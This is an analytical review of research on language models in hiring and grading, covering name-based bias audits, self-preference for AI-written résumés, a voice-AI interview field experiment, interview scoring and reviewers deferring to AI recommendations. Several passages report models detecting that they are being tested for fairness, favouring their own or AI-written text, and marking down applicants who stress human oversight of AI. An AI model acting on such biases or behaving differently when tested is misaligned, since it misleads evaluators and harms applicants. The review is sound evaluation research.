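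GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the 12 other models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured them most, by 5.80 points. The researchers suspect that developers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected and then improved. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the evidence for a change between generations comes from a single 2023 model. The job advertisements gave only the company, job title, place and date, so the models had no list of requirements to apply. A name may matter less when the model has more relevant information.

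### Why name tests disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% is the share of tests with a statistically significant difference, and with about nine million scores even a small difference can be significant. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the same data to measure how large the differences were. They had one of the three models select the top 50 applicants for each job, then divided the less favoured group's selection rate by the other group's.

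Comparing White men with Black men gave an average ratio of 0.763. The ratio fell below 0.8, a common American warning level, in 55% of cases, and below 0.666, a stricter definition of discrimination, in 21%. All three percentages describe a real bias in these models, but a headline that quotes only one can make the problem look four times as common as a headline that quotes another.

The format of the question may also affect whether a test finds bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge people seeking jobs, loans and emergency care. The models rated people from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked them in groups of four. Earlier work on charitable aid had suggested that models favour minorities when rating people one at a time but penalise some of them when ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran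 found no such reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

A result like this could mean that the test was too weak, but for rankings of job applicants the researchers collected extra data and could rule out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a list of four. Being listed first improved a résumé's rank by 0.11 places. Roy and colleagues' models favoured résumés that came later, so an employer cannot assume that the first résumé always has the advantage. The job résumés came from only 12 base profiles, and names were the only sign of race, so the finding does not show that these models are free of discrimination.

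Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same profile under four names, the result was always a tie, and in a separate session the models labelled the request a test of fairness or bias about 89% of the time. The results were similar when the profiles differed only in a hobby. A tie between identical résumés is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats ordinary applicants. In their main ranking test, Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison by giving the four applicants different qualifications and rotating the names among them. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their models only one applicant at a time.

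The comparison group also matters. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that some models scored résumés lower when they had a name, whatever race it suggested, while others scored them higher. Comparing only Black names with no name could therefore have made a reaction to names in general look like racial bias. Hispanic names may also suggest that the applicant is an immigrant, so *AgentFairBench* (2026) does not treat its results for these names as effects of race.

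Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that six small models gave women lower scores when the job advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". The researchers told the models each applicant's gender and race, and found in a further test that these labels were the main cause. Large models reading an ordinary résumé may not react this way.

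An employer therefore learns most by testing its own model, prompt and job advertisements. Buying whichever model did best in a published audit is a poor substitute, because different audits can rank the same models differently. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten auditing tools on ten leading models and found that the tools' rankings agreed more than chance would predict only for age bias, and even that result did not hold in further checks.

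### Résumés written by the model that reads them

A screener should also ignore who or what wrote the text. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own writing above comparable writing by others. It matters in hiring because many applicants now write their résumés with the same models that employers use to screen them.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Each model read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. The researchers then showed the model its own summary and the original, without the rest of the résumé or any job description, and asked which was stronger. They measured self-preference as the percentage of choices for the model's summary minus the percentage for the human one. A model with no preference scores 0, and one that always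 picks its own summary scores 100.

Eight of nine models scored between 26 and 98. Xu and colleagues then adjusted for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé, because the models might simply write better summaries. The five larger models still scored between 67 and 82. GPT-4o's score of 82 means that it would pick its own version about 91% of the time when the two versions were equal on these measures.

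Such measurements capture only part of what makes writing good, so the researchers also had 18 people compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summaries even when people had preferred the human-written ones. This check is useful but small, with three people and 30 pairs for each comparison.

"Self-preference" may be a misleading name for much of the effect. When the models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the preference was far weaker. After the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 to 16 points, Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. The results look more like a general preference for AI-written prose, with an additional preference for their own text in certain models.

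To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five applicants' résumés in two versions, one with the original summary and one with a summary written by the model. The model then picked four of the ten for interview. An unbiased model would pick two of each kind on average, but the versions with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. Their advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the car trade.

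It is not entirely clear whether these percentages are ratios or differences in percentage points, though the paper uses "more likely" for the latter elsewhere. If 60% is a difference in percentage points, AI-written versions got 80% of the interviews, or 3.2 of every four. If it is a ratio, they got about 2.5 of every four. The effect on actual shortlists is probably smaller, because the simulation gave every applicant an identical rival, whereas real applicants differ in experience and skills.

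### Two remedies and what they cost

Xu and colleagues first told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. They then tried a majority vote, in which two very small models with little self-preference could outvote the main one.

| Model | Self-preference before | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 (down 26%) | 30 (down 63%) |
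| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 (down 62%) | 23 (down 71%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 (down 17%) | 29 (down 60%) |

The paper's introduction gives the range of reductions as 17% to 63%, but the largest reduction in its results is 71%. The instruction is easy to add, but two of the three models still had a strong preference with it.

The vote looks much better, but a simple calculation shows why an employer should be careful with it. Suppose two coins replace the small models. If the main model picks its own text with probability *p*, the panel picks it with probability

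0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

With two coins voting alongside the model, the panel's bias score is exactly half that of the model alone, so GPT-4o's 82 would fall to 41. But a screener that picks the better of two applicants 96% of the time would do so only 73% of the time if two coins could outvote it. The small models cut the bias by more than coins would, but Xu and colleagues report only the reduction in bias. An employer would also need to know whether the panel could still recognise the better applicant, and could test this with Castleman and colleagues' pairs.

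### Applicants who write without AI

These results suggest that applicants who write their own summaries are at a disadvantage when a model screens them, at least with models like those tested, all from 2024 or earlier. Applicants who use AI don't have to guess which model the employer has, since a summary from a rival model may do about as well. The preference was weaker but persisted when Xu and colleagues had the models only polish the human summaries. An employer that forbids applicants to use AI and then screens them with a model could therefore reward those who break the rule.

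Some of the advantage would exist with human readers too. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which computer help with writing improved applicants' résumés and increased hiring. Such help may be especially valuable to people writing in a second language. But employers can learn less about an applicant's own writing from a polished summary once anyone can produce one. Applicants who lack access to a good model, or who object to using one, are still at a disadvantage.

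Applicants may also do worse if their résumés express caution about AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 real résumés to express different attitudes to AI, leaving the qualifications unchanged. One version stressed, in a professional and constructive tone, checking AI's output and keeping people in charge of decisions. All seven models preferred a version that did not mention AI to this cautious one. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the cautious version's share of losses was 62 percentage points higher than its share of wins, while for Claude 3 Haiku the difference was six points. The effect was small compared with that of real differences in qualifications. Still, an employer hiring someone to supervise an AI system might screen out the cautious applicants it needs.

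Employers can limit the problem by removing the opening summary before the model reads the résumé, since most of the facts are elsewhere. This would not remove every advantage, because applicants can also have AI polish their job descriptions. To measure what remains, an employer could have a model reword a sample of old applications without changing any facts, screen both versions, and count how many applicants move on or off the shortlist.

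## Job interviews conducted and scored by AI

Applicants who pass résumé screening usually face an interview, where someone has to ask questions that draw out useful answers and someone has to judge those answers. A language model can do either task or both. The best experiment so far tested a model that only asked the questions, and the evidence on how well models judge the answers is much weaker.

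### A field experiment with 70,000 applications

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received about 70,000 applications for entry-level jobs paying roughly $280 to $435 a month. It randomly assigned 60% of eligible applicants to an AI voice agent and 20% to a human recruiter, and let the other 20% choose between the two.

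Each AI interview opened with a statement that the interviewer was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Speech recognition software turned the applicant's answers into text, a language model generated the next question, and another program read it aloud. The AI and human interviewers followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics, including work experience, career goals and willingness to work changing shifts. Both kinds of interviewer could adapt their follow-up questions to the applicant.

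Applicants then took a standardised test of English and reasoning. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer the applicant a job.

The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers. The counts in this table come from an earlier version of Jabarian and Henkel (2025).

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
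| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 | |
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) | 12% |
| Started the job | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) | 17% |

The July 2026 version reports the same increase in offers, more job starts and higher retention, and adds that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed a month later. When the researchers surveyed the company's recruiters, only 15% predicted more offers, and nearly half predicted worse retention.

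About 82% of the people who started work were still there a month later, whether a person or the AI had interviewed them. More AI-interviewed applicants stayed because more of them started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's university, reports that among those who started, people interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay, but in the paper the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. Equal retention is a good result, because if recruiters had lowered their standards for AI-interviewed applicants, the additional hires would probably have left sooner.

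PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, which the researchers had registered in advance. Jabarian became the company's unpaid chief AI economist after the study ended.

### Why the AI interviews led to more offers

Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to the AI interviews being more uniform. If one recruiter asks every applicant about night shifts and another often forgets, anyone comparing their applicants is partly comparing the interviewers. The voice agent followed the guide more closely but still adapted its follow-up questions, a combination that Jabarian and Henkel call "controlled variance".

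The transcripts support the first part of this explanation. In the 2025 version, AI interviews covered 6.8 topics on average and human ones 5.5. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, an unsigned blog post about the January 2026 version, reports that the AI's questions were closer to the wording of the guide (a similarity of 0.59, compared with 0.43 for human interviewers) and that it covered topics in a more consistent order.

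It is less clear that this uniformity caused the additional offers. In the human interviews, applicants who were asked about more topics were more likely to get an offer, but probably partly because recruiters cut interviews short when applicants were ineligible. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet a requirement, for example by living too far away. The AI did so in about 7%. Covering more topics in these interviews would not have made the applicants eligible. Once Jabarian and Henkel adjusted for test scores and other differences, the number of topics no longer reliably predicted offers, although whether the interview was complete still did.

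The recruiters also gave the AI interviews less weight. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points when recruiters had conducted the interview themselves, but by about 7 points when the AI had. With AI interviews, recruiters relied more on the language test. This is a little surprising if the AI interviews contained better information, though recruiters may trust a conversation more when they took part in it.

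The experiment also changed both who conducted the interviews and how recruiters judged them. Recruiters judged their own interviews from having conducted them, but judged the AI's from recordings and transcripts. In the in-person centres, they scored the AI interviews slightly higher, averaging 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90. They might have scored a colleague's interview just as generously if they had only heard a recording of it. A fourth group, with one recruiter asking the questions and another judging the recording, would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of splitting the work.

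None of this matters much to an employer with similar jobs, because the arrangement as a whole produced more hires who stayed. But the AI only gathered evidence and people judged it, so the experiment doesn't support letting a model decide whom to hire. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, examined 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and found none establishing that a system can safely make the final decision. Jabarian thinks current voice AI is best suited to roles with many applicants and structured interviews. Interviews for senior posts are harder for AI because the best question often depends on an unexpected answer.

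### Applicants' choices, failed calls and waiting times

Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. Convenience is a likely reason, since the voice agent was available at any hour, including right after the invitation. Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person (47.5 versus 49.8 out of 100 on the reasoning test). An employer that offers a choice and then compares the two groups could therefore wrongly conclude that AI interviews produce weaker candidates.

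In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to continue with an AI, and in 7% the system failed. The 12% increase in offers already accounts for these cases, because the researchers compared everyone assigned to each group. A more reliable voice agent might therefore increase offers further. But the average gain doesn't help an applicant whose call failed, so an employer needs a person to call that applicant back.

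Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly overall, though they found the AI less natural. Fewer reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.3%, compared with 6.0%). However, only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and the 6.0% represents about 22 people. The survey also measured how applicants felt, not whether equally qualified men and women had equal chances.

Among applicants who interviewed by phone and went on to start work, the hiring process took 22 days with the AI and 19 with a person. The median time from application to interview was shorter with the AI, at 0.32 days compared with 0.51, but the decision then took 6.69 days after an AI interview and 2.58 after a human one.

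eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI interviews. The 2025 paper measures the days that passed, which include time spent waiting in a queue, and not the hours that recruiters worked. A recruiter who has just finished an interview can decide at once, whereas a recording has to wait until someone listens to it.

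Savings are also uncertain where wages are low. Jabarian and Henkel estimate the number of interviews needed to recover the cost of setting up the system as

n = F / (c_H − c_AI)

where F is the set-up cost and c_H and c_AI are the costs of one human and one AI interview. With a set-up cost of $10,000, a human interview at $2.48 and an AI interview at $1.30, the employer breaks even after 8,475 interviews. If the AI interview costs $3.03, it never does. In a high-wage country, where a human interview might cost $6.37, the cheaper AI would break even after 1,972. These are rough estimates, and they leave out any additional time that recruiters spend listening to recordings.

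### When the AI also writes a report

*Better Together* (2025) describes another pair of field experiments, in which an AI conducted structured interviews of 30 to 40 minutes. The AI also wrote a report for the recruiter summarising each applicant's skills. Recruiters still chose the applicants, but the model selected what went into the report. If it leaves out an applicant's best example, a recruiter who reads only the report will not know about it.

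The researchers advertised four real jobs, received 4,323 applications and invited every applicant to an AI interview, which only 1,108 finished. In the first experiment, some recruiters received the reports on these applicants along with their résumés and résumé scores. The applicants stayed the same and only the recruiters' information changed, so it must explain any difference in the recruiters' choices.

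Three-quarters of the applicants dropped out, and those who remained were probably keener on the job. The second experiment added the AI interview to an ordinary hiring process, so its results combine the effect of the interview itself with the effect of applicants dropping out. An employer that does the same may get better hires partly because less interested applicants have left, and a long application form might deter those applicants at lower cost. The employer may also lose good applicants who have little free time or object to talking to a machine.

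### A five-point scale with two effective categories

Many employers now use asynchronous interviews, in which applicants submit answers online without talking to anyone. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithms often assess the answers. If a language model's score determines who goes forward, the model does the work that PSG left to its recruiters.

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten questions common in interviews, such as "Tell me about a time you failed". The prompt told each model to act as an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon and rate an answer from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". The 4,600 ratings were bunched together:

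| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| No Hire | 0% |
| Leaning No Hire | 14.0% |
| Leaning Hire | 77.2% |
| Hire | 8.4% |
| Strong Hire | 0.43% |

The study measures this bunching with entropy, which is 0 if every rating is the same and highest if all five are equally common. If p is the share of each rating,

H = −Σ p ln p = 0.707

The ratings have an entropy of 0.707, which is 44% of the maximum for five categories (ln 5, or 1.609). The effective number of categories is 5 to the power 0.44, or 2.03, so the ratings are about as varied as if the models had divided them evenly between two categories.

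The figure is weak evidence of how language models would rate real applicants, because all ten answers came from a popular online list of model answers. If the answers are about equally good, an excellent interviewer would also give most of them the same rating. "No Hire" may be missing because none of the answers was terrible. Testing whether the language models can use the whole scale would require answers that range from terrible to excellent, along with ratings by experienced interviewers.

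The same problem affects the study's claim that identical answers get different ratings depending on the type of question. Each question had its own answer, so a lower rating for "Tell me about yourself" could mean that the answer was worse.

The comparisons in which the answer stays the same are more convincing. GPT-5.4 Pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4 mini rated them "Leaning Hire" every time. An employer that interviews everyone rated "Leaning Hire" or above would interview these applicants if it used GPT-5.4 mini but reject them if it used GPT-5.4 Pro.

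The models also differed in how consistent their ratings were over repeated runs. The study reports each model's intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in its ratings that comes from differences between answers rather than from chance. It ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The study's text counts only one model above the usual threshold of 0.75, but its results show three. A model can have a low value even if its ratings change little between runs. GPT-5.4 mini scored only 0.34, largely because it gave nearly every answer the same rating, which left few differences between answers to detect.

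### Scoring the answers of future school principals

Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, asked aspiring school principals in Tennessee how they would hire teachers. In one written question, participants had to choose between a strict teacher with excellent results and a popular one with weaker results. In a video interview, they explained how they would fill every vacancy with an effective teacher. The study used trained human scorers and collected 188 written answers, averaging 49 words, and 124 interview answers, averaging 253.

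People and six models scored the answers with the same detailed rubrics. Some criteria were fairly concrete, such as whether the participant gave priority to academic achievement or to involving parents. Others required more judgement, such as how convincing the reasoning was. Each model scored every answer ten times, and the researchers used the average.

The better models came close to the human scores. On a typical criterion, GPT-5's average score differed from the human average by 5% of the scale, or 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-4o often agreed with the average human score more closely than the human scorers agreed with one another. That comparison favours the models, because averaging the human scores removes some individual error. The models' scores were also averaged over ten runs, so an employer that runs a model only once would probably get somewhat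 lower agreement.

Agreement was stronger on the concrete criteria than on the quality of reasoning. This probably explains part of the contrast with the nine-model audit, in which the models had to give a single overall rating without a definition of a good answer. Employers would do better to ask a model whether the applicant described a specific conflict and what they did about it than to ask whether to hire them. Adding scored examples to the prompt also improved agreement, though only slightly for the strongest models.

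Rubin and Grissom suggest that people need to score only 6% to 15% of the written answers to get within 10% of the true level of agreement. This looks too optimistic, because they averaged the results of 50 random samples of each size, so high and low estimates cancelled out. An employer would have only one sample, and with 10 or 20 answers its estimate could be much further off.

The models' stated confidence was of little use for choosing which answers a person should check, because about nine in ten confidence ratings fell between 0.6 and 1. The researchers recommend checking the answers whose scores vary most over repeated runs. This finds borderline cases but can miss large errors, because a model can repeat the same error in every run, as the mathematics tests in Brussels showed.

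The score gaps between men and women, and between White and other participants, did not differ significantly between the models and the human scorers. But 87% of the participants were White, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also could not detect a bias that the models and the human scorers share.

The participants were volunteers in a research project, so they had less reason than job applicants to rehearse or to write what a model might reward. Rubin and Grissom do not claim that the scores are valid, since nobody yet knows whether high scorers hire better teachers. PSG's data would allow a test of whether scores predict job outcomes. A model could score the recordings without recruiters seeing the results, and researchers could then compare both sets of scores with how long people stayed and how well they worked. The test would cover only people who were hired,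 but it would still be more informative than another comparison with human scores.

### Accents, speech impairments and disability

A spoken interview adds a source of error that a résumé does not have. If the speech recognition software mishears an applicant, the model may ask the wrong follow-up question, and anyone who relies on the transcript will judge words that the applicant never spoke. The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate:

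(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Suppose an applicant says "I have not missed a shift" and the transcript reads "I have missed a shift". One word in six is missing, so the error rate is 17%, but the meaning is reversed. Another transcript could have the same error rate and do the applicant no harm.

The Philippine experiment is a fairly easy test of how voice agents deal with accents. Jabarian and Henkel describe the Philippine accent as close to a typical American one, which is one reason American companies place call centres there, and the jobs required fluent English. The 7% failure rate is an average over all applicants, and the rate could be higher for groups whose speech the software recognises less well. PSG's recruiters could catch transcription errors by listening to the recordings, which a model that scores only the transcript cannot do.

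An employer can test whether accents affect scores by having speakers with different accents record the same answers, then comparing the transcripts and scores. This is similar to testing a résumé screener by changing the name. If the scores differ only where the transcripts contain mistakes, the speech recognition is at fault. If the transcripts are correct but the scores still differ by more than they do when the same recording is scored repeatedly, the system may be reacting to the voice itself.

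Speech impairments can cause problems before the interview is scored. A voice agent has to detect when an applicant has finished speaking, and it may mistake a long pause by someone who stammers for the end of the answer. Waiting longer would help that applicant but slow the conversation for everyone else. Jabarian and Henkel note that long delays break the flow of a conversation and can make it more stressful, which gives developers a reason to keep the wait short.

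Scoring can add to the disadvantage. In PSG's human interviews, applicants who used a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences were more likely to get an offer. A model trained on such decisions could learn to mark down people whose disability makes them speak in short sentences. Some of this preference may be reasonable for a call centre job, which requires clear speech, but it would be much harder to defend when hiring a programmer or an accountant.

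Disabled applicants also have to decide how much to reveal about their disability. Zhao and Wei cite a 2026 review by Guler and Zhu of disability in AI hiring, which covers the tensions over disclosure and the risk of prejudice against disabled people. If an employer offers a human interviewer only on request, an applicant may have to explain a disability before anyone has considered their qualifications. If the employer offers everyone the choice, applicants do not have to give a reason. In PSG's phone interviews, recruiters could not see whether an applicant had chosen the interviewer or been assigned one. The human interview would also have to be about as quick to arrange as the AI one, or applicants who need it could lose the job while they wait.

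## Human reviewers who follow the model's recommendation

PSG's recruiters made every hiring decision themselves, and in the Brussels mathematics courses a person could change any mark. In a survey quoted by the University of Washington (2025), 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewers notice the model's mistakes. Experiments with résumés and school work suggest that reviewers often accept these mistakes.

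### An experiment with biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports usable data from 528 Americans recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. In each round, participants read a short job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Half of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as construction manager, and half were badly paid, such as housekeeper.

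Four of the five applicants were equally qualified men, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Their names and their memberships in student or cultural associations indicated their race. The fifth applicant's work history was in a different occupation. Participants chose three applicants, so those who left him out had to pick two men from one group and one from the other, which showed which group they had favoured.

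The first round had no AI. In the other three, participants saw recommendations they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had simulated them with a chosen amount of bias. The moderate bias towards White applicants copied the results of real embedding models, and the researchers reversed it for comparison. In the severe version, the simulated AI recommended both men from one group and neither from the other.

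| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI favoured White men | Well-paid jobs: people did | Badly paid jobs: AI favoured White men | Badly paid jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White men | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White men | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| White men only | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
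| Non-White men only | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI, people did not significantly favour either group. When the AI recommended only one group for a well-paid job, they favoured that group about 90% of the time. Around half would have done so anyway, so the recommendations changed roughly 40 choices in 100. When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. This result is more worrying for employers because a reviewer cannot detect a moderate bias from a single set of five résumés.

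Distrusting the AI gave participants little protection from its bias. Among those who called the recommendations poor, the share favouring White men for well-paid jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only the other candidates. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them shifted their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, with White men recommended for the well-paid jobs and other men for the badly paid ones. When equally severe bias ran against the stereotype, their choices shifted by 49 points. They may have resisted only the bias they recognised, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

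Taking an implicit association test before choosing applicants seemed to help. The test is a sorting task that uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person links racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first chose applicants who did not fit the stereotype about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the 13% figure combines all the rounds, including the one without AI, so it does not show that people copied the AI less.

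### How closely this resembles a recruiter's work

The experiment probably exaggerates how readily a recruiter would follow a model. The four qualified men were equally good, so participants had no reason to disagree with the recommendations and could use them to break the tie. Because the AI also never recommended the unqualified applicant, the results don't show how often people would reject a clearly better applicant because a model recommended someone else.

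Participants also had little at stake. They earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes and would never have to work with anyone they chose. They picked the unqualified applicant in 345 of the 2,300 rounds (15%), and Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds. A recruiter has to justify a shortlist to a manager and usually knows the job better.

On the other hand, recruiters may have hundreds of résumés to read and less than a minute for each. Experience may not help them resist the bias, since participants who had hired people before were no better at it. This is weak evidence about full-time recruiters, because few people on Prolific are likely to have that job. An experiment with professional recruiters and real applications would be much more informative.

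### Recruiters who feel in control

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. Nearly all of them felt that they alone made the hiring decisions, but their descriptions of their work often suggested otherwise.

One recruiter used an AI agent to screen résumés and moved the 15% it approved to the next stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent followed her instructions. Another compared her screening tool to a filter and saw no need to double-check the applicants it removed. A third passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers, who could read the full transcripts but very rarely did.

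The AI had often shaped the decision before any applicant appeared. One director's team used Google's Gemini to turn a conversation with the hiring manager into interview questions and a rubric, then changed little. If such a rubric leaves out patience with difficult customers, every interviewer may neglect that quality, even though no model has scored or rejected anyone. Surati and colleagues therefore call generative AI an "invisible architect". An employer that counted only how often recruiters overruled the AI would miss this influence.

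The interviews show how these recruiters think about their work, but not whether they would have hired different people without AI. The sample is also small and selective, and most participants came from 560 people the researchers contacted on LinkedIn. Some recruiters gave examples of AI improving a decision. One had been reluctant to consider an applicant because a colleague knew her, but changed her mind after the applicant made ChatGPT's shortlist and did well on a test.

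Recruiters who distrust AI do not necessarily judge applicants more carefully, and a recruiter who overrules the model on a hunch can make the result worse. Several recruiters were suspicious of polished, possibly AI-written résumés and relied more on gut instinct or on whether someone would fit the company's culture. One admitted that this left a lot of room for her own bias.

### Teachers who see a wrong mark first

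Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was deliberately wrong. The right mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so the teachers could work out the right mark themselves. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to be told that the 5 came from either an AI or a colleague.

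The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the right one. A teacher who raised the 5 to 7 when the right mark was 8 left a gap of 1. PsyPost reports that when the original mark was too low, the average gap was 22% larger if teachers thought the mark came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. A gap of 1 mark would become 1.22. That difference may be small for one exercise, but it would matter if a model marked a whole school too harshly.

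The teachers had an easier task than most reviewers because they were given a list of what was right and wrong. Every teacher saw a mark before giving their own, so the experiment compares trust in AI with trust in colleagues but doesn't measure the total effect of seeing a mark first. A trial in the AEA RCT Registry, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, could measure that effect. Each teacher marks several pieces of work, and the software randomly decides for each one whether to show a suggested mark.

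Any suggested mark can act as an anchor, a first number that people adjust too little. A teacher who would have given an essay 14 on her own might raise a suggested 10 only to 12 and think she had corrected it. Numbers from software can be particularly persuasive. According to *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, a report that an essay is 87% AI-written looks precise even to teachers who know such detectors make mistakes.

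Teachers' own accounts are more reassuring. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot in the Seattle area in which teachers did not treat the AI's output as final and some doubted its scores. The teachers were volunteers, and probably more interested in the technology than most. Their accounts are also compatible with anchoring, since a teacher can sincerely believe a mark is her own decision even if the AI's suggested score led her to lower it.

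### Ten thousand applicants and a shortlist of 500

A reviewer can correct only the cases she sees, even if the model does not influence her. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a job and 800 of them are suitable. A model passes 500 applicants to a recruiter and rejects the rest.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Model rejects | 450 | 9,050 | 9,500 |

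A recruiter who judges all 500 shortlisted applicants perfectly will remove the 150 unsuitable ones, leaving 350 suitable applicants. But the model has already rejected the other 450 suitable applicants, so reviewing the shortlist more carefully can't raise the share of suitable applicants who get through above 44% (350 of 800).

The recruiter also cannot tell how many suitable applicants the model rejected. If only 400 of the 10,000 had been suitable and the model had passed the same 350, it would have wrongly rejected 50 people instead of 450, but the recruiter would have seen the same 500 applications.

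Reviewing every rejection would solve this in principle. At one minute each, roughly the pace in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the 9,500 rejected applications would take 158 hours, or about four working weeks. An employer that bought the model to save time is unlikely to spend that long. An employer that says a person reviews every rejection should be able to show how long the reviews took, because an afternoon is too short for a recruiter to read 9,500 applications.

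Reading a random sample takes much less time. Suppose the recruiter reads 200 of the 9,500 rejected applications and finds nine suitable people. That is 4.5%, which suggests that the model wrongly rejected about 430 people in all. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 230 to 790, and even the lower end would be a good reason to change the prompt or the cut-off. As with random audits of school tests, the sample helps only the nine people found in it, unless the employer then screens the other rejected applicants again.

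The recruiter should not know that the model rejected these applicants. If she knows, she may find reasons to agree, much as participants in the experiment followed the AI. The employer could mix the 200 rejected applications with 200 that the model passed, remove the scores and have her judge all 400. This would also show whether she agrees with the model's acceptances.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

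If reviewers record their own judgement first, the model cannot influence it. For this reason, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests withholding the AI's decision until the end. The résumé experiment gives some indirect support, because participants favoured neither group when they chose without AI. The experiment did not test whether they would have kept those choices after seeing a biased recommendation.

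Reviewers may still defer to the model once they see its answer. The software should therefore keep their first judgement and ask for a reason if they change it. An exam board could then count how often its examiners move their marks towards the model's, and have another examiner check whether those changes were improvements. The main drawback is that people still have to read everything.

Blind second marking also keeps the human's judgement separate from the AI's. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compares an instructor's marks with GPT's on 70 handwritten exams, each with six essay questions, and explores how they could work together. The University of Cambridge suggests using large differences between human and AI marks to find undergraduate work that needs another look, with a person always deciding the final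 mark. This check misses errors that the human and the AI share. Whoever settles a difference should not know which mark came from the AI, since the Greek teachers were slower to correct a harsh mark when they thought an AI had given it.

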